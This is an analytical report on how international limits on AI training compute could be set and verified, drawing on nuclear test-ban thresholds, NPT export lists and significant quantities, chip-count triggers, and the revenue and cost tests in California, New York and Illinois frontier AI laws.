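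Confidential computing, a promising feature of recent chips that is already in commercial use, keeps data secret while a program works on it. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has tested it with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The test ran code that all three could inspect, using data that none had to reveal to the others. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it.

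*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a multilateral treaty most needs, including secure FLOP counters and cryptographic proof of training, are among the least mature. It estimates that the critical ones will take six to eight years or more: 18 months to four years of development, then about four years before enough of the new chips are in use. By then the supply chain may no longer be so narrow. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, chip manufacturing spreads and training is distributed across many sites, eroding governments' leverage by about 2032.

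Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They agree that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but think five years of serious effort would be enough. They reach this view even though they deliberately assume that developers can spread large runs across small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

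Part of the disagreement comes from different engineering plans. The longer timetable is for building security into new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones. Harack and colleagues instead propose separate verification hardware in data centres, along with a neutral data centre for the checks. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one device of this sort in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that achieving a small margin of error with separate devices might require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors, and that the most thorough network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

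Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, with the others as backup. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

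They also limit their main claims to large projects that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 50% utilisation, 3,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Their system might therefore support a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in time, but this is weak evidence that it could support one of 10^24. They don't think governments could enforce a limit at any fixed amount of compute indefinitely, as chips and algorithms improve.

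Whistleblowing and interviews could start soonest because they need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and data-centre staff and suppliers might also report a violation. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would probably involve far fewer people, and automating AI research could shrink the teams behind larger runs too.

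If governments signed a treaty before the technical methods for verifying it were ready, they would have to rely heavily on physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections can often substitute for immature technology, given enough political will. Countries would have to admit a rival's inspectors to some of their most sensitive facilities, and each time the threshold was lowered, the inspectors would have more buildings to enter.

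## How verification set the thresholds in nuclear test treaties

Nuclear test treaties are the closest precedent for a numerical limit that rival governments check from outside. The limit applies to yield, the energy an explosion releases. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Verification largely decided which tests the treaties covered and what form the limits took, but it explains much less well why the best-known limit was set at 150 kilotons.

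### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, says the talks failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the verification procedures that the other two thought necessary. They disagreed mainly about inspections on Soviet territory. Other countries can detect a test in the atmosphere by collecting the radioactive debris it spreads. But underground tests and earthquakes both send out seismic waves, and Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the site when they couldn't tell which had happened.

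The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal unless their debris crossed a border, which it sometimes did. Timerbaev (2007), a former Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the Soviet and American governments made serious complaints to each other about it. They said little in public, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2013). Both preferred to overlook possible breaches rather than endanger the treaty.

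### Why 150 kilotons

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted a new agreement for their summit in Moscow. The Soviets first proposed a complete test ban, but the Americans rejected it, partly because they doubted they could verify it. The remaining option was a threshold on underground tests.

In *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the one major attraction of a threshold was that the United States could choose a level that it could verify and that allowed the tests it wanted to continue. They considered levels from about 140 kilotons down to 2 kilotons in hard rock. They expected other countries to laugh at the highest level unless it came with a firm commitment to lower thresholds later. They called the idea of a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement".

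Weapons designers pushed the threshold up. Ernest Graves, who worked on the treaty from within the American nuclear weapons programme, remembered an initial proposal of 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories objected that this limit would stop them from improving warheads. They wanted to test lighter warheads of the same yield, which could go on smaller and cheaper missiles. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, passed on Nixon's decision that the threshold must be at least 100 kilotons.

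Political concerns and uncertainty in measuring yields pushed the threshold down. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger told Nixon in June 1974 that a threshold as high as 500 kilotons would be essentially meaningless, because yield estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, warned that the public would see a very high threshold as no limit at all. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger thought the choice between 75 and 150 kilotons made little difference to the United States.

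Timerbaev gives a more dramatic version, heard from a former deputy of Kissinger's in 1984. In this version, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon then insisted on 150 at the summit. The records from 1974 fit this only partly. Kissinger had already described 150 as the provisional American position at the June meeting, before the summit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Moscow records him presenting 150 as the American proposal and Brezhnev accepting it as "a big concession on our part". Earlier bargaining over 600 and 200 is possible, but the evidence for it is a second-hand recollection.

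None of these accounts attributes the 150-kiloton limit to what seismographs could measure. A much lower threshold was probably verifiable even then. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that the United States could readily monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Both militaries could accept the 150-kiloton limit. Timerbaev notes that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads.

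Verification had more influence on the form of the limit. Soviet officials had considered a sliding scale, with one or two tests a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. They dropped it partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than they were willing to accept. They then suggested two thresholds, with unlimited tests below the lower one and an annual quota between the two. The limit became a single maximum after Kissinger rejected the quota as unverifiable, since a country could set off several devices at once.

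The negotiators also had to deal with explosions for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union wanted to keep using nuclear devices to dig canals and develop oil fields, but outsiders can't distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test. A separate treaty in 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion and allowed foreign observers at large group explosions. The weapons treaty had taken about three weeks to draft, and the civilian one took a year and a half. Negotiators who want to exempt medical or scientific models from a compute threshold might face similar trouble, because inspectors would have to establish what a training run was for.

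Both militaries also wanted time before the limit applied. Nixon ordered a programme to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976, and the negotiators set the starting date at 31 March 1976. At the June meeting Admiral Thomas Moorer recalled that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests before the 1963 treaty. A long delay between signing a compute treaty and applying it would give developers the same reason to hurry.

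### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude, a measure of the strength of the seismic waves:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

The logarithm is to base 10 and the yield is in kilotons. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and they differ from place to place. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these values for the main American and Soviet test sites:

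- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

If a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada constants give a log(yield) of (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.69, which is a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk constants give (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or 2.2, which is about 160 kilotons. The first result looks like a flagrant violation, while the second is within the margin of error of a legal test.

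The deep rock under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the seismic energy from an explosion. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the waves well and an explosion of the same size looks larger there from a distance.

A yield estimate can be disputed even when the calibration is for the right site. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) quotes another calibration for Kazakhstan, with b at 0.77 instead of 0.75. With that calibration, the estimated yield for the same tremor is about 140 kilotons, which is under the limit.

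The geology also shows why the negotiators were wise to define the limit as a yield. In June 1974 the US Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, recommended a seismic threshold of magnitude 5.8 for both countries. By the constants above, that would have allowed the United States about 210 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviet Union only about 63 at Semipalatinsk. Magnitudes measured in 1974 may not match the later scale exactly, but any mismatch would be far too small to explain the gap. The Americans agreed to a yield limit on condition that the Soviet Union supplied geological data and tested weapons only at specified sites. The treaty's protocol also required each side to report the yields of two past or future tests in each geologically distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments.

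### Accusations and a joint experiment

The two countries were due to exchange data when they ratified the treaty, but neither ratified it. Both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit anyway. American analysts therefore had to judge Soviet tests without the calibration data the treaty was supposed to provide, and they disagreed about how far to correct the Nevada formula.

In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Soviet Union of violations. The same year, in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, Sykes and Cifuentes calibrated the Soviet site with a different type of seismic wave. They confirmed that the site differed greatly from Nevada and found that the seven largest Soviet tests had yields close to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration was unconvinced and told Congress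 in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

The Office of Technology Assessment found this charge weak. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, and the same methods put roughly as many American tests above the limit. Some estimates above the limit are unavoidable, because if a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be too high.

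At the time, officials usually described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two. For a reading of 150 kilotons, this means that the true yield would lie between 75 and 300 in 95 cases out of 100. A country that tests at 300 kilotons cannot rely on this uncertainty to hide the violation, because the random error in a given reading could just as well exaggerate it. Each further test above the limit raises the chance that at least one reading will clearly show a violation. A calibration error is more dangerous because it shifts every reading from a site in the same direction. It can hide a series of violations or, as probably happened here, make a compliant country look guilty.

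The obvious remedy was to measure a few explosions at the test site. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the nuclear device and the expanding shock wave crushes it. They calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing, to within a factor of about 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above that size, which meant admitting foreign staff and equipment each time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a few calibration explosions would make ordinary seismic methods about as accurate. CORRTEX also cannot detect secret tests, because it works only where the host has let inspectors in.

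In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. *mb Bias and Regional Magnitude and Yield* names the experiment as the most notable source of corrections for individual test sites, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. New protocols came in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

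The new rules allowed on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and measurements like CORRTEX above 50 kilotons. Inspection rights therefore began at less than a quarter of the 150-kiloton limit. If they had begun at the limit itself, a country could have avoided inspection by declaring a lower yield than it planned.

### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly, so a test they plan at 150 kilotons may come out higher. The Soviet side raised the problem in 1974, and the two governments reached an understanding, outside the treaty text, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either government could demand consultations about them.

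Neither government defined a "slight" breach. In 1976 Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, set out American policy in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* and told the ambassador in Moscow not to commit to any size of breach. The United States would keep designing tests for yields up to 150 kilotons while looking for ways to make accidental breaches less likely. The policy left the size vague because a permitted margin of 20 kilotons would soon have become a limit of 170. As a result, the two governments had no agreed figure to separate an accident from a violation when the accusations began.

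### Zero yield

Many critics thought 150 kilotons far too high. A speaker in the Congressional Record objected in 1974, before the signing, that a threshold near 100 kilotons would do little to reduce the number of tests. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) argued for a much lower threshold in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, after the Reagan administration had ruled out a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment outlined a way to lower the threshold in stages. Governments would start at 10 kilotons but build a monitoring network good enough to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, then lower the threshold as experience showed what the network could do.

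When negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in 1994, the nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small explosions, but their proposed limits ranged from the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tons. In August 1995 France and the United States backed a ban with no exemption, and the other nuclear powers eventually agreed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans any nuclear explosion, without giving a numerical threshold or defining an explosion.

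The standard objection to a comprehensive test ban is that nobody can verify that a country has stopped testing entirely. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small secret tests. A country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can make the seismic signal up to 70 times weaker. The Office of Technology Assessment thought such cavities were impractical for tests of 10 kilotons but feasible for tests of a few kilotons. It saw no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably tell a muffled test below 1 or 2 kilotons from a mining blast or a small earthquake.

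It replied that every monitoring system has a lower limit, so the question is whether a test below that limit would matter enough to outweigh the benefits of the ban. A cheat would need to be confident of escaping detection by satellites, informants and intercepted messages as well as seismographs. Khalturin and colleagues later found that typical mining and construction blasts produce signals 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than the most efficient explosion of the same size. By their formula, a one-kiloton mining blast produces a signal like that of a well-placed explosion of about 10 tons or less, so far fewer blasts resemble a nuclear test than seismologists had feared.

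A threshold of zero also avoids the 1980s dispute over yields, because once monitors have established that a nuclear explosion took place, nobody needs to estimate its yield to call it a violation. But the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, so there is still disagreement over whether it bans laboratory experiments that release tiny amounts of nuclear energy.

The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several have not. One of these is the United States, whose Senate voted against it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

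### From explosions to training runs

Countries can detect underground nuclear tests from abroad. In 1985 instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, 3,800 kilometres away, without any Soviet help. A training run produces no comparable signal, and although power use and heat might reveal a data centre, they don't show what its chips are calculating. The United States and the Soviet Union could observe the 150-kiloton limit for 14 years before they agreed on inspections because their own seismographs gave them a rough check from the start. Parties to a compute treaty would therefore need something like the 1990 protocol, with on-site access and instruments, much earlier.

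Estimating training compute poses almost the same calibration problem. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the length of a training run, but not whether utilisation was 20% or 60%, can only narrow the total FLOP to a threefold range. The gap between the Nevada and Semipalatinsk estimates was about as wide. Governments could use the same remedy by having both sides measure an agreed training run in each country before any accusation depends on the result.

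An AI treaty would have less reason to copy the tolerance for accidental breaches, because a developer can count operations during a training run and stop before the threshold, whereas a weapons designer learns the yield only after the explosion. Inspectors' estimates would still need a margin, and the duty to consult would be useful when an estimate falls just above the threshold.

The test treaties offer little guidance on how long a threshold should last. Designers kept developing new warheads under the 150-kiloton limit, but a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974. By contrast, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each time methods improve. Negotiators also cannot avoid measurement by setting the threshold at zero, as the 1996 treaty did for nuclear tests, unless they want to ban AI training altogether.

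## Nuclear trigger lists and significant quantities

The 150-kiloton limit was part of the test treaty itself, so changing it would have meant amending the treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves its technical rules to separate documents. Most of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, cameras and audits, known as safeguards, to check that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. One set of technical rules lists the equipment that suppliers may export only under safeguards, and the other sets how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect. Governments have revised the lists many times but have not changed the quantities since the late 1970s.

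### An undefined phrase

Under Article III of the NPT, members may not supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing such material, a phrase the treaty does not define. A reactor vessel clearly qualifies, but some pumps and valves could be used just as well in a chemical factory, and a supplier that applied the phrase to more items might lose orders to one that applied it to fewer.

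According to a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026), 15 supplier governments began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition and on export conditions that would keep competition fair. In 1972 they settled on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and one for equipment such as reactors and uranium enrichment plants. Together the memoranda are called the trigger list, because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. For example, a country outside the NPT that wants to import a listed reactor part must accept safeguards on the material the reactor uses or produces. The committee's decisions are not legally binding, and its members apply the list through their own export laws.

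India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology imported for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven governments began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also included suppliers outside the NPT. The group published guidelines with its own trigger list in 1978. According to its official history, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it emerged in the early 1990s that an NPT member had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed equipment. The group responded in 1992 with a second list, covering dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule, which gives governments a basis for controlling an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a weapons programme.

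### How the lists change

Both groups amend their lists by consensus, without changing the treaty text. In November 2025, for instance, the Zangger Committee narrowed its control on heavy water, which slows neutrons in some reactors, to exports meant for reactor use. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) also corrected its dual-use entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. It lowered the range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate and added helium to the entry. The IAEA published the updated lists on 21 April 2026.

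Larger revisions take longer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began a full review of its lists in 2010 and finished in 2013 with 54 amendments. It then set up a permanent group of technical experts to advise on which entries to add, delete or update.

Governments apply changes at different times. The Nuclear Suppliers Group announces amendments every year and sends them to the IAEA for publication every three years, and each government chooses whether to act on the announcement or wait for the publication. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes a US rule that implemented changes from June 2019 and June 2022 together, so the older ones had waited at least three years. Such a delay hardly matters for the temperature range of a turboexpander, but if a compute threshold changed in the same way, a developer could spend those three years training in whichever country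 was slowest to apply it.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

IAEA inspectors use the "significant quantity" to judge how large a discrepancy in a plant's nuclear material would matter. They need such a standard because a plant that processes plutonium can't account for every gram, as some of it collects inside the equipment and all measurements have errors. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium the figure is 8 kg, but a country that holds that much under safeguards breaks no rule. Because the figure is a standard for inspectors, it is more like the detection limit for secret data centres than like a licensing threshold.

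The IAEA also estimates how quickly a country could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. Inspectors should discover a diversion in roughly that time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary uses these estimates to set detection goals, which determine how often inspectors visit. In the table, uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and enrichment raises its share.

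| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
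| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself more time in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. The American think tank FDD (2017) noted that inspectors still had minimum goals for quantity and timing there, but that the IAEA no longer reported whether they met them.

### The dispute over the values

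In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) notes that the Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained only 6.1 kg of plutonium. American designers had tested devices with 1 to 2 kg by 1951, and much of what they knew has since become public. Cochran and Paine also wanted the quantities to be well below the minimum for a bomb, because a country could take a little material from each of several plants.

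A smaller significant quantity would require inspectors to act sooner, as a hypothetical fuel plant illustrates. Each year, 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the plant's equipment. The operator can measure this amount to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. With a significant quantity of 8 kg, inspectors would become seriously concerned after about five years. With 1 kg, they would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

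The IAEA replied that it had reviewed the values repeatedly, each time weighing the amounts needed, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason to change them. It added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so a diversion of 7 kg could still be detected. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the IAEA's expert advisers proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results, and said explicitly that they were not requirements.

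The defence is reasonable, but in the plant example the number still determines when inspectors must act. An IAEA spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. He estimated that lower values could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. The plutonium industry also objected, because it would have had to refit its plants to measure smaller amounts. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, had a technical objection. He doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with so little material and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

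The IAEA still uses the same values. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. He calculates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among the members who would have to pay for it.

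Cochran finds the detection goals just as odd. A country with plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts in ten days, but the goal is to detect the missing material within a month. Ten days would also be too short for the IAEA to write a report, put it to its board and have the board refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

### Sixteen chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a rule much like a trigger list. Alongside its FLOP thresholds, it prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

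This trigger applies to hardware, an input to training, regardless of how the owner uses it. Inspectors can count chips without seeing training records, which avoids disputes over synthetic data or merged models. The rule also takes effect before anyone trains a model.

The limit leaves the kind of margin Cochran and Paine wanted for plutonium. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft's approval threshold in about 15 days but would need four years to reach the level it bans. A violator would have to combine about six groups of 16 to finish a banned run within eight months.

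The analogy is limited because AI chips are general-purpose. A uranium centrifuge has few uses besides enriching uranium, whereas the same H100 can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or run a scientific simulation. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's test, such a chip would belong on the dual-use list because its makers did not design it especially for dangerous training runs. Controls on dual-use exports depend heavily on the buyer's intended use, which is a weak safeguard for chips because an owner can switch them from harmless to forbidden work by loading different software. The draft therefore requires monitoring of all large groups of chips, including the many that nobody would ever use to train a frontier model.

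A list of named chips would also allow the kind of evasion that led to the dual-use list, since a developer could build a cluster from unlisted chips. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids most of this problem, because every chip counts according to its capacity. But someone has to keep the conversion rule up to date. A new chip might match the H100 at 16-bit precision and be twice as fast at 8-bit, and the treaty would need to specify whether it counts as one H100 or two.

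### How long misuse would take

The IAEA ties inspections to the time a country would need to misuse its material. This idea transfers fairly well to chips, where the equivalent is the time a site would need to complete a forbidden run. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who visited a site with 16 H100s once a year would arrive in time. A site with 1,000 could finish between two monthly visits, and one with 100,000 could finish within hours. The largest sites would need continuous monitoring and a way to stop a run at once. Detection after the fact is also less useful than it is for plutonium, because inspectors may be able to recover missing metal, but the owner of a finished model can copy it.

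However, these times become outdated as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb of a given design does not change. Cochran and Paine argued that the IAEA's value had been wrong from the start, but a chip limit could be right at signature and become wrong soon afterwards. At the nine-month doubling rate quoted earlier, 16 H100s could achieve after three years what 256 could at signature, and a capability that would have taken the 16 chips four years would take them three months. To restore the original margin, the members would have to lower the limit to a single H100. Scher and colleagues would try to slow this process by restricting research on algorithms, but inspectors would probably find such a restriction harder to verify than the number of chips in a room.

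The IAEA's "effective kilogram" adjusts the quantity of nuclear material for its quality. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), so 100 kg of uranium counts as 4 effective kilograms at 20% enrichment and 81 at 90%. Negotiators could try to weight compute in a similar way, by the efficiency of the methods used. This would be harder than measuring enrichment, which a laboratory can do from a sample, because developers keep their best methods secret and the value of those methods differs from task to task.

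### Values outside the treaty text

The trigger lists and the significant quantities both show that a treaty can work with technical values that are not in its text. But only the lists have kept up with technology, so moving a number out of the text is not enough to make it easy to change. The difference is probably due to who bears the burden of a change. Adding a machine to an export list mainly means paperwork for the firms that sell it, and suppliers benefit from all having the same rules. Lowering a significant quantity means more inspections, and members have to pay for them and admit the inspectors.

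A chip limit would be more like a significant quantity in this respect. If members halved it from 16 chips to 8, many more rooms would need monitoring. An AI treaty could put the limit in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text, but this would help little unless members had also agreed in advance how to pay for the extra inspections. The 1977 values also show the risk of starting with a rough figure, because the IAEA adopted them as provisional and still uses them.

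Suppliers' groups can also act quickly because they leave most countries out. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group meet in confidence, and governments outside it have complained that it imposes rules on them without their participation and denies them nuclear technology. Its members have made large exceptions to their rules as well as small corrections. From 1992 they required buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but in 2008 they agreed to supply India's civilian facilities although its military programme remained outside safeguards. The makers of advanced AI chips are concentrated in even fewer countries. Their governments could probably agree on a new chip limit, or an exception for a favoured customer, faster than a full conference of treaty members could.

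## Triggers based on money

Negotiators could also base the threshold on money, using either the cost of the training run or the size of the developer, usually measured by yearly revenue. Legislators in California and New York first wrote cost tests into their bills, but the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since adopted all use revenue.

### The cost of a training run

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using the average price of cloud compute (chips rented by the hour) at the start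 of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The dollar figure was a late addition to SB 1047. An earlier version covered any model trained with 10^26 operations, and any model likely to be as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that replacing the capability test with a cost condition severely weakened the bill. New York's RAISE Act also originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost condition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

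A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly joins the same two numbers with "or" instead of "and". Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the dollar figure has no effect under "or", because any run that expensive already exceeds 10^26 operations. Under "and", the dollar figure sets the threshold, and the amount of compute needed to reach it rises each time prices fall. California's regulator could not have prevented this under SB 1047, because the dollar amount moved only with inflation. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed only the FLOP number, starting in 2027.

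### The size of the developer

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and companies with the same owner, so a high-revenue group can't avoid being classed as large by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

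New York adopted the same two numbers in amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates to 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed version keeps the $500 million test. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

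All three laws use compute to determine whether a model is covered and revenue to determine how much its developer has to do. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. A large company must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments, and in Illinois it must pay for a yearly independent audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois senate passed, come closest to licensing. Both bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

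A revenue threshold is easy to apply because companies already calculate their revenue for tax authorities and investors, and last year's figure is available before a training run begins. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, and the criteria for that review include whether developers can tell early that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this.

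Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with a billion dollars from investors and no sales could train a model far above 10^26 operations and still count as small. A company whose sales passed $500 million in February would still count as small until the following January. In SB 53, the California legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. An early New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act would have handled the company without sales better. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, if at least one model had cost more than $5 million.

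SB 1047 applied only to nongovernmental developers, and so do the laws in New York and Illinois. New York also exempts academic research at its universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A treaty with similar definitions would leave out military and national laboratories, whose projects rival governments would probably most want it to cover.

### What money has in its favour

A high enough dollar threshold exempts developers who could not afford to comply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and an outside estimate of $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A threshold of $100 million would therefore have been close to the cost of frontier models in 2023 and well beyond the means of most universities and startups.

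Large sums are also hard to spend unnoticed. A private company that spends $100 million on a training run leaves purchase orders, bank transfers and invoices, and its investors and auditors will want to know where the money went. A government can hide the same sum in a military budget, so its spending is much harder to detect.

A dollar threshold differs from a FLOP threshold mainly because it allows more compute as chips improve, without anyone revising it. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips. At that pace, $100 million would buy about 27 times as much compute after ten years. A FLOP threshold would cover more and more small companies unless treaty members voted to raise it, while a dollar threshold would continue to cover only the biggest spenders without a vote.

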